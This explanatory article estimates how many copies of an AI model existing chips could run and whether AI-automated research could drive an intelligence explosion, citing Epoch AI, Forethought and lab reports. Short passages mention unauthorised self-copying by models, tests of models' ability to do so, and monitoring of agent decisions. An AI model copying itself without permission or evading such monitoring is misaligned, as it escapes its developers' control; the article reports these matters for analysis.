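# Can an AI be copied at scale and use human knowledge to speed up its own improvement?

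## What copying an AI and giving it human knowledge would involve

Large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consist mainly of billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is useful. After training, the company that owns the numbers can run as many copies of the model at once as its chips allow. Much of this use is now for AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group from universities, AI companies and policy institutes, report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. A company could therefore set many copies to work on a better AI, with access to most of what people have written, and then give the better AI the same job. Some researchers think this could fit years of progress into months. Others expect the copies to spend most of their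 time waiting for things that copying does not supply, such as chips for experiments.

### Why a model can be copied and a researcher cannot

Training an AI model produces a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and suitable chips can run the same model. As the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wrote in 2022, in a passage that *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes, "The knowledge does not die when the hardware dies." Hinton contrasted this with what he called mortal computation, in which what a machine learns is useful only to the hardware that learned it. *Mortal Computation* (2023) explains that when such hardware fails, its knowledge and skills are lost too, including its quirks.

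A researcher's skill is mortal in this sense because it sits in one brain, and the next person has to learn it again through years, sometimes decades, of teaching. The number of researchers in the United States took about seven decades to grow a hundredfold, according to Chan and colleagues.

A developer pays to train a model once and can then run many copies of it. According to *Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), while each running copy needs a few dozen. Because every copy starts with all the skill of the original, a company can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person.

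A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model, with its own task and working memory. A thousand copies start out identical and diverge as they work on different tasks. What one copy learns does not change the model's weights, so it reaches the others only if the copy records it where they can find it or the developer trains a later version on it. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies that share knowledge much better than this, with a central model that uses summaries or direct changes to its weights to absorb what its copies have learned. Patel is describing future systems that can do almost anything a person can, and gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

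Copying an AI also copies its flaws. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of error, ten thousand instances of it will too, and they may well overlook it in the same places. The critic Eryk Salvaggio similarly objects that today's agents are many instances of the same training. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that a loop of improvement needs diverse inputs.

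An agent is a copy that has tools and a goal and works through many steps without a person directing each one. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes how its staff came to use agents. Until about 2025, they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted the answers into a text editor. They then began using agents that wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents were also running the code and delegating hours of work to other agents. The developer authorises all of this copying and controls the chips it runs on. A model that copied itself elsewhere without permission would be a security failure, which has different causes and is covered in a separate literature.

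### What the copies run on

Copying a trained model takes almost no computing power, but running the copies takes a lot. The computing power used to run trained models is called inference compute. The computing power used for the experiments and training runs that produce new models is called research compute. A company draws both from the same stock of chips, so a chip that is running a copy isn't available to test that copy's ideas.

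Software progress loosens the constraint by getting more capability from the same chips through better algorithms, data and training methods. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a 700-fold reduction between 2019 and 2026 in the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at predicting text. Software progress also reduces the computation needed to run a model, which matters more directly for the number of copies.

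The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the connection in one line. In the models of the process that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reviews, the amount of AI labour is a product:

L = C × A

Here C is the computing power devoted to the work and A is the efficiency with which the AI uses it. Doubling A has the same effect as buying twice as many chips, and it needs no factory. Chan and colleagues single out software because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Ord cautions that growth in L is growth in the quantity of work, a "labour explosion", and doesn't show that copies think better than their predecessors. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the same AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

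Erdil and Besiroglu argue that because a model is trained once and run many times, a company that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies and also train the next model with twice the computing power, which makes each copy more productive. They model output as proportional to I × T^c, where I is the compute for running the model, T is the compute for training it, and c measures how well one can substitute for the other. They had earlier estimated c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling both I and T multiplies output by four. The two kinds of compute can substitute for each other only over a few orders of magnitude at most. The formula also assumes that twice as many copies produce twice as much, which is plausible for answering customers' questions but much less obvious for research.

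### Three layers of human knowledge

Human knowledge reaches an AI in different ways, and the infrastructure behind it can be divided into three layers: the written record, the live internet with its tools, and the institutions that produce, check and store what people know.

AI models acquire human knowledge through training. Chan and colleagues note that developers have relied heavily on text from the internet and demonstrations by experts, and this gives models a wider range of knowledge than any person has. Patel's example is Llama-7B, which is small by present standards but already contains more information about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert has. A model's weights store a compressed trace of its training data, so it can reproduce a great deal but is unreliable on details. The weights contain nothing that people wrote after the training data was collected.

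A copy uses the live internet and other tools mostly when it runs, after training. If the developer connects it to them, it can search for a paper published that morning, query a database, or execute a program and look at the result. Training and running overlap, however, because recent training in mathematics and coding also has models make their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed. A model may therefore have had plenty of practice with tools before it is deployed. It still cannot learn the current state of the world from training, including the results of experiments that nobody has run yet.

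Laboratories, archives, companies and peer review make up the institutional layer. A model learns from what these institutions have published, but it doesn't interact with them during training. A running copy can do so only through people or through channels that people have opened. In at least one early case in AI research, described by Chan and colleagues, an automated system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. AI research is unusually accessible to such systems because its experiments run on computers, so an agent with enough chips can run them itself. In biology, an agent would depend on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

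Tacit knowledge is missing from all three layers. It is know-how that people pick up by practice and have not written down, such as a sense of which experiment is worth a week of computing time. Anthropic's account places the remaining human advantage roughly in this area, in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Patel imagines a company running a million copies of its best engineers with their tacit knowledge intact. Copying would preserve that knowledge, but training would first have to put it into the weights, and the written record contains little of it.

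### Good's argument

The claim that machines designing better machines could lead to runaway improvement goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

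Good described the idea as early as 1959, according to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine by the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. People often omit this condition when they quote him, but Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* includes it.

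Good's argument required a machine better than any human designer. With copying, a machine that only equals a good researcher might be enough, because a company could run so many of them (at least millions on one developer's present chips, by Chan and colleagues' estimate). Neither version of the argument shows that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the idea, conceded this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he recast the issue as one of returns, meaning how much additional thinking an AI gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself. If returns are low, the improvement peters out. If they are slightly above break-even, it compounds at a pace something like ordinary economic growth, and it becomes explosive only if they are high.

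### Helping with research, doing all of it, and accelerating

The term "recursive self-improvement" is used for three different situations, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. Ord uses it for the whole range, from people doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, whether progress explodes or gradually stops. Anthropic reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The broader sense, a loop in which AI helps to make better AI that then helps more, is more convenient as long as the stages are kept distinct.

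In assisted research, AI does part of the work and people do the rest. The leading companies work this way now. People there still choose the goals and judge the results, even where agents write most of the code.

Full automation means that AI can do all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold at the point where AI, on its own, can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. They add that regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs for some time after that.

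Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up through the loop alone, with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. The term describes the pace of progress, regardless of who does the work. When the gains come from software on a fixed stock of chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. Definitions of "intelligence explosion" also vary. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematical case in which capability goes to infinity in a finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of advances in months or less.

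Full automation does not guarantee acceleration. Suppose AI does all the research at a company and doubles its own efficiency in one year, so the same chips now support twice the workforce. If the next doubling requires twice as much research as the last, it also takes a year, and the pace holds steady. If it requires three times as much, because the easy ideas have gone, it takes eighteen months, and progress slows even though no humans are involved. If it requires one and a half times as much, it takes nine months, and the doublings keep getting faster for as long as that ratio lasts. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good's argument omits this step.

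Conversely, progress in their model could accelerate even while a fixed number of people still did part of the work, if the AI contribution grew strongly enough. They estimate that the loop is currently too weak for this, though it appears to be strengthening. Published experiments are consistent with that estimate. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that has not been peer reviewed, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that systems can keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change, but they find no demonstration yet of improvement that reliably accelerates.

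### Four questions and four views

The question of whether an AI can be copied at scale and use human knowledge to speed up its own improvement combines four questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

- How many copies can run? This is largely arithmetic about chips and efficiency.
- Do more copies bring proportionally more progress? The calculation above took for granted that twice the workforce does twice the research, and human laboratories seldom manage that.
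- What does access to knowledge add, beyond what training has already put into the weights?
- Which outside limits bind, and how soon? Even an AI that designed its own successors would still need datacentres, as Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, observes.

There are four competing views on these questions. The runaway view is that copies running on chips companies already have would improve software fast enough to keep speeding up their own work. The compute view is that ideas are worth little until tested, so the supply of research compute sets the pace no matter how many copies are producing ideas. The civilization view, a version of which Yudkowsky attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, is that the power to advance technology lies in a whole society of specialists, firms and tools, and one AI's work on itself would add little by comparison. The physical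 and social view is that progress will have to wait for chip factories, power grids, laboratory experiments and regulators, none of which gets faster just because there are more copies.

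## How many copies existing chips can run

To train a model, a developer's chips process trillions of words in a few months and repeatedly work backwards through the model to adjust its weights. A single copy in use produces only a few dozen words a second, so the same chips can run a great many copies once training ends.

### The sum in steps

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a developer trains a hypothetical model using 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips then carry out about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

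Language models read and write text as tokens, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce one token, the chips perform roughly two operations for each active parameter, meaning each weight the model uses for that token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. A model with 100 billion active parameters requires about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

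If the chips ran the model as efficiently as they trained it, they would produce about 290 million tokens a second. They are usually less efficient, because a copy writes its tokens one after another and the chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. At a tenth of the training efficiency, they produce about 29 million tokens a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, that is enough for some 580,000 copies. In one line:

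copies = (operations per second × relative efficiency) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per copy)

This is compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of a few dozen chips for each running copy, because that many chips are needed to hold one set of weights but can serve many sessions at once. Each time the chips fetch part of the weights from memory, they use it to compute the next token for every session they are serving. If the chips in the example were H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) and training used 40% of their peak speed, there would be about 145,000 of them, and each group of 32 would serve about 130 copies at once.

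### How the answer changes with the assumptions

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Copies |
|---|---|
| Starting example | 580,000 |
| 50 billion active parameters | 1.2 million |
| 300 billion active parameters | 190,000 |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 58,000 |
| Three-quarters of training efficiency | 4.3 million |
| Each copy keeps 1 million tokens in working memory | 58,000 |

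The sizes of leading models are trade secrets. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, had between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters. A training run as large as the one in the example could also produce a much bigger model. If that model had a trillion active parameters, the same chips could run only a tenth as many copies.

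The example is cautious about efficiency. If training used 40% of the chips' peak speed, a tenth of that, as in the example, is 4%, just below the 5% to 30% that Denain and colleagues assume for chips running a model. They also assume that companies run models with less precise numbers, stored in four or eight bits each, which lets the same chips do more operations a second.

Memory can matter more than arithmetic when copies work on long tasks. Each copy has to store a record of what it has read and written in its session, called its context, and the chips read that record for every new token. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Suppose that half of this holds the model's weights and the other half holds contexts. The 580,000 copies would then have about 10 gigabytes each. If a token takes up 100 kilobytes (designs vary several-fold), that is room for about 100,000 tokens, the length of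 a fairly short novel. An agent that needs a million tokens of code and notes in its context would take up ten times as much memory, so only a tenth as many agents would fit. Denain and colleagues note that the speed at which chips can read their memory is also typically what limits the writing of new tokens in a long context.

Long reasoning reduces how much work each copy finishes, but the number of copies stays roughly the same. Recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and an agent may write far more while it tries things and corrects its mistakes. On software tasks from the research organisation METR that take a person about an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At 50 tokens a second, that takes between half an hour and five and a half hours, so a copy can take longer than a person to finish the job even though it writes much faster.

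### More copies or faster copies

A company can also use its chips to run fewer copies at higher speed. If total output stayed the same, the chips in the example could run 58,000 copies at 500 tokens a second. In practice total output would fall, because a group of chips has to run fewer copies at a time to produce each copy's next token sooner, and so generates fewer tokens each time it fetches the weights. A company that makes its copies ten times faster can therefore usually run fewer than a tenth as many.

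Making each copy faster may still be worthwhile, because a faster copy can finish a long argument sooner when every step depends on the one before. More copies can't shorten such an argument much, although a thousand of them can try a thousand fixes for a bug in an afternoon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a similar point about extra computing power, which can lengthen each AI researcher's reasoning as well as add more researchers. Speed is of little use, though, while a copy waits for an experiment to finish.

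*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a scenario that begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The copies would provide 900 times as much labour (30 × 30) as the researchers they replaced.

Whether present chips could support such a workforce depends on how many tokens a second "30 times human speed" means. Denain and colleagues assume that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. Thirty times that is about 250 tokens a second, and the chips in the example could run at most 116,000 copies at that speed. The number of copies is much lower if human speed is measured on the METR tasks, where GPT-5 would have to produce between 28 and 280 tokens a second to match a person. Thirty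 times human speed would then mean between 830 and 8,300 tokens a second, and the same chips could run between 3,500 and 35,000 copies, before allowing for the efficiency lost at higher speeds. The Forethought paper considers larger hardware, since one of its estimates supposes a training run of 10²⁸ operations, twenty times the size of the one in the example.

The paper also cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how later gains might be divided. A millionfold increase in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra chips, might give 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. That would turn 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed into 30 million at 120 times human speed. The amount of work would rise about 4,000-fold, and the rest of the gain would go into making each copy more capable. The paper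 treats all these numbers as rough and calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### From copies to workers

To convert copies into workers, Denain and colleagues first estimated OpenAI's total output of tokens. They estimated that the company had chips equivalent to about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough to produce 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. They checked this range against usage. ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day, so assuming 4,000 tokens per message and adding an allowance for business customers gave about 20 trillion tokens a day. Their final median estimate was 19 trillion.

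The number of workers depends on how many tokens equal a day's human work. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, that is about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI's output would equal the work of about 80 million people. If the METR tasks are a guide, GPT-5 needs between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's human work, so the output would equal the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Denain and colleagues estimated about 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

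An older method gives a much lower figure, about 100,000 workers. It divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, which Denain and colleagues take to be 10¹⁵ operations a second. But nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and that number is a poor guide to how much computing an AI needs for a given task. Token counts from real tasks seem a better basis, although there are none for tasks an AI can't do.

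A copy is not the same as a human worker. Denain and colleagues stress that their estimate applies only to tasks that AI can already perform, and that people can do many things that current systems cannot do with any amount of computing power. The number of tokens equivalent to an hour of human work also varies by task. GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than the thinking-speed measure would assign to a person, but it may use a million on an hour's programming. A copy can also run around the clock, which amounts to three eight-hour shifts a day. Applying the METR range to the example makes 580,000 copies working day and night equivalent to between 310,000 and 3.1 million workers.

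Even the low end is much larger than the number of people who do this research. Denain and colleagues put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, as saying that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations. Millions of copies would outnumber AI researchers many times over, as Chan and colleagues' estimate also implies. It is less certain that the extra copies would add much, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

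### How fast the number could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling about tenfold a year, the computing power available for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold, and they multiply the two rates. The number of human researchers grows by at most about 4% a year.

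The tenfold figure comes from comparing prices. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model released in late 2022, initially cost $20 per million tokens. Less than three years later, a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04. More recent data point to a slightly faster decline. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, who found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill.

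However, cost is an imperfect guide to the number of copies. It also falls when chips get cheaper or a company accepts a smaller profit margin, and neither makes an existing chip produce more tokens. Multiplying the fall in cost by the growth in computing power therefore counts some of the hardware improvement twice.

The supply of chips has also been growing faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled each year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power has also grown fourfold a year. Combined with the newer cost figure, fourfold growth would let a company run about 50 times as many copies each year at a fixed level of ability, though this estimate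 carries the same risk of double counting.

The 25-fold figure assumes a fixed level of ability, but companies seldom keep running last year's model just because it has become cheap. They usually move to a better model that costs more per token, or let the model reason for longer. The number of copies of the best model then grows much more slowly, so 25-fold is a poor forecast of how many copies a company will run. MacAskill and Moorhouse see this shift as a reason to expect total research effort to grow even faster, which is reasonable, since a company would choose better models only where they were worth more than extra copies.

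They expect slower growth in some scenarios, partly because chip and power supplies may not keep up. In their conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year in the decade after it matches human research effort. They imagine a starting population of 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts, against roughly 10 million human researchers worldwide. The AI population would overtake the human one in about 17 months if it grew 25-fold a year, or in almost three years if it grew fivefold a year.

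### How many agents companies run now

Companies use far fewer agents for research than these calculations would allow. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its main internal platform had been running about 30,000 research and engineering agents at a time the month before, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is about a twentieth of the number in the example, though the example's chips are not Anthropic's and agents on other internal platforms may add to the total.

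The Forethought illustration also happens to use 30,000 AI researchers. Those hypothetical researchers match top experts, think 30 times as fast as people and need no human colleagues. Anthropic's agents still work with people, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had not reached full autonomy in any part of the research it measured.

Anthropic also said that its monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August. If the same 30,000 agents made all of those decisions, each made one about every 80 seconds on average. An agent can write several thousand tokens in that time, but it may spend much of the time waiting for a program to run. The number of running agents is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power they use.

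OpenAI measures its agents' working time rather than their number. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. That is about 25 hours of agent time, equivalent to slightly more than one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked.

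The UK AI Security Institute found that models were succeeding more often in controlled tests at the tasks that unauthorised copying requires, but it judged at the time that they were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

### What else the chips are needed for

Agents doing research have to share chips with paying customers. The estimate of 7 million workers is based on 19 trillion tokens a day, which is close to what OpenAI's customers were already using. To put all 7 million to work on AI research, OpenAI would have had to stop serving its customers. OpenAI says its median researcher by agent use was already using more than $600 of computing a day in August, at the prices outside customers pay. For the heaviest tenth of users, the figure was over $7,000.

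Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) also finds that customers' demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* discusses complaints about usage limits and blocked tools, from developers who build on AI models, as possible signs of a shortage. A company that has to turn customers away gives up revenue whenever it sets aside more chips for its own agents.

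The rest of a company's chips are used to develop new models. Denain and colleagues estimated that 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to running models and the remainder to training and experiments. Most of that remainder probably does not go into the long runs that produce finished models. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, most R&D computing spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went to other work, such as experiments and trial runs. Safety research also needs chips, and at Anthropic it took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research in a sample week in July, according to CNA.

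The example assumed that a developer would use an entire training cluster to run copies, at the expense of all this other work. Companies can move chips between uses quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra in one kind of training fell by 59%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Little capacity stayed idle, so a company that wanted many more research agents would have to take most of the chips from other work or buy new ones.

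## The case that copies could drive runaway improvement

On the runaway view, copies of an AI would improve the software they run on, and each improvement would allow more copies to work on the next one, even if the company never bought another chip.

### From an argument to a model

The best-known modern version of the case for runaway improvement is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad (2024), a critic of the idea, explains the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In this argument, an AI's intelligence improves at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the AI does its own design work, the effort grows with its intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty falls as the AI improves, growth is even faster, and in one of Bostrom's examples it becomes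 infinite after 18 months. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper left the timescale open, from seconds to years.

Neither writer had much data on how the difficulty changes. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took a standard equation from the economics of innovation and filled it in with figures from AI research. Four months later, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used the equation to make a forecast.

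The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues gave the argument a much wider group of backers. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They claim that preliminary evidence suggests software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion, but they accept Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop is still too weak to start one. Eth and Davidson are among the 22, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's work.

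### The condition for acceleration

Let S be the level of software, measured so that doubling S is as useful as running twice as many copies on the same chips. Let R be the amount of research effort. The equation, leaving out constants, is:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements are to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional rate of growth:

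growth rate of S = R^λ ÷ S^β

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire them. Once AI does all of it, R is proportional to S, because doubling S doubles the workforce. Putting S in place of R gives:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

The growth rate therefore rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, that is, only if r = λ/β is above 1.

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. When software doubles, twice as many copies are at work. They duplicate some of each other's efforts, so they raise the pace by 52% rather than 100% (2^0.6 is 1.52). Improvements also become harder to find, which cuts the pace by 29% (2^−0.5 is 0.71). Overall, the pace rises by about 7%, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If the first doubling takes three months, the second takes 2.8 months and the third 2.6. Because each doubling is shorter than the last by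 the same proportion, even an endless series of them would take only about 45 months in total.

Now suppose λ is only 0.4, so r is 0.8. The extra copies raise the pace by 32%, which isn't enough to offset the 29% cut, so each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. The table compares the two cases, assuming the first doubling takes three months in both.

| Total improvement in software | Time taken, λ = 0.6 | Next doubling, λ = 0.6 | Time taken, λ = 0.4 | Next doubling, λ = 0.4 |
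|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 22 months | 6 weeks | 42 months | 6 months |
| 1 million-fold | 34 months | 3 weeks | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1 billion-fold | 39 months | 11 days | 24 years | 2 years |

An r below 1 rules out runaway improvement, but progress could still be fast for a year or two once AI can do all the research. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and software first doubles in one month. Software would then improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing down. They think that gain is roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain from software and chips together.

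In the faster case, the infinity at 45 months means only that the equation no longer describes anything real. A fixed set of chips can do a fixed number of operations a second, and every copy needs some of those operations, and some memory, to run. No software could make a pocket calculator perform like a top expert. As software approaches the best that the chips allow, fewer improvements remain, so r falls, and it reaches zero at the limit. The acceleration ends well before that, when r drops below 1. Chan and colleagues add that some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many copies are available, a limit on parallel research that the economist Philip Trammell has analysed.

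### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did nearly all the work. If the number of researchers and the level of software both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. Epoch AI estimates that in image recognition, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. The central estimate of r is therefore 1.4, with a wide 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

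Eth and Davidson also list Epoch AI's central estimates for four other areas: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a mathematical method for planning problems), 1.6 for the amount of data that trial-and-error learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They consider these less relevant to leading AI models than the figure for image recognition.

Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 and adjust it in five steps.

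| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count gains in ability as well as efficiency (doubles r) | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Allow for computing power for experiments that no longer grows | 3 |
| Allow for algorithms that work only on ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first row is a direct estimate of r. The others combine limited evidence with judgement, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. For example, the doubling in the second row is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. With 1.7 instead of 2, the same steps end at 1.02, almost exactly break-even.

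Because of this uncertainty, they use a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. They give equal probability to equal proportional steps, so r is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, hence their estimate of a 60% chance of acceleration.

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The central estimates for three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, although two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

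How soon this happens depends on the size of λ and β as well as their ratio. Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, as if extra researchers helped one another more than they got in one another's way. That seems optimistic for a workforce that grows many times over. Davidson and Houlden assume a λ of 0.6. With that value and the same r, the tenfold increase would take about three years.

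### The jump at the start

Replacing a company's researchers with AI would speed up software progress before any feedback took place, so the loop would start from a faster pace than today's. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, the AI workforce supplies 900 times as much labour as the researchers it replaces. They estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

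Davidson and Houlden reached this range by comparing several methods. One was a survey of five AI researchers, who estimated that such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress 2- to 20-fold, with an average of about 5-fold. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of overall progress, so they convert this average into a 10-fold speed-up in software. When asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the researchers gave answers that implied a 28-fold speed-up.

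Another method used interviews conducted for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development. The researchers interviewed thought that a tenfold cut in their computing power would slow them by only 40%, and *AI 2027* derived a 21-fold speed-up from this. Davidson and Houlden's own equation gives a 15-fold speed-up. In that equation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress about 2.8 times as fast, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by a further 5.5.

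They chose a median below most of these figures because weaker AI systems would have found many of the easier improvements before full automation arrived. This correction is sensible, but the five researchers' survey answers are still guesses, because nobody has observed a research workforce grow 900-fold overnight.

### The distance to the limits

How long progress could continue depends on how much better software can get. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could still improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten before reaching its limit.

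The first part is the gap in learning efficiency between AI and humans. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning. If the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, it learns about 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. They widen this estimate to a range of 100 to 1,000,000 times.

The second part is the gap between human learning and the best possible learning, which they estimate by multiplying several factors. People see far less data in a lifetime than a system as large as the brain could use, and only a fraction of what they see is relevant to AI research. Evolution also had to build the brain from slow connections between neighbouring cells, while copies of an AI might exchange what they have learned directly instead of putting it into words. The product is between 4 and 14 powers of ten, which they reduce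 to between 4 and 10 because some factors may overlap.

Davidson and Houlden call this input especially uncertain and partly guesswork. The gains would be far larger than any on record. By comparison, the training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, a little under three powers of ten. However, the record covers only a few years of research by a small human workforce, so it is weak evidence of where the limit is.

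### What the forecast says

To combine the estimates, Davidson and Houlden ran a simulation many times, each time drawing values at random from their ranges. It covers the period after AI can do all AI research, and it assumes that the company's chips stay fixed and that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons. A "year of progress" means as much overall AI progress as software and chips together have brought per year recently. The table gives the chance of each outcome, to one significant figure.

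| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 60% | 40% |
| 10 years or more | 20% | 10% |

Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. The forecast also rules out 30 years of progress in one year unless someone finds a fundamentally new way to build AI. This makes it more cautious than Bostrom's view that a transition of days or weeks was plausible.

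Most of the speed in the central forecast comes from the jump at the start. If software improves eight times as fast while the chips stay fixed, overall progress is four times as fast, because software accounts for half of it. The loop then adds little, because in the model r falls steadily as software approaches its limit. An r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to that limit. With every input at its median, the pace peaks about 15% above its starting level and then declines, and the first year brings about three years of progress. Self-sustaining acceleration on the scale that Good imagined requires a higher r and more distant limits, which is why the chance of ten years of progress in one year is only 20%.

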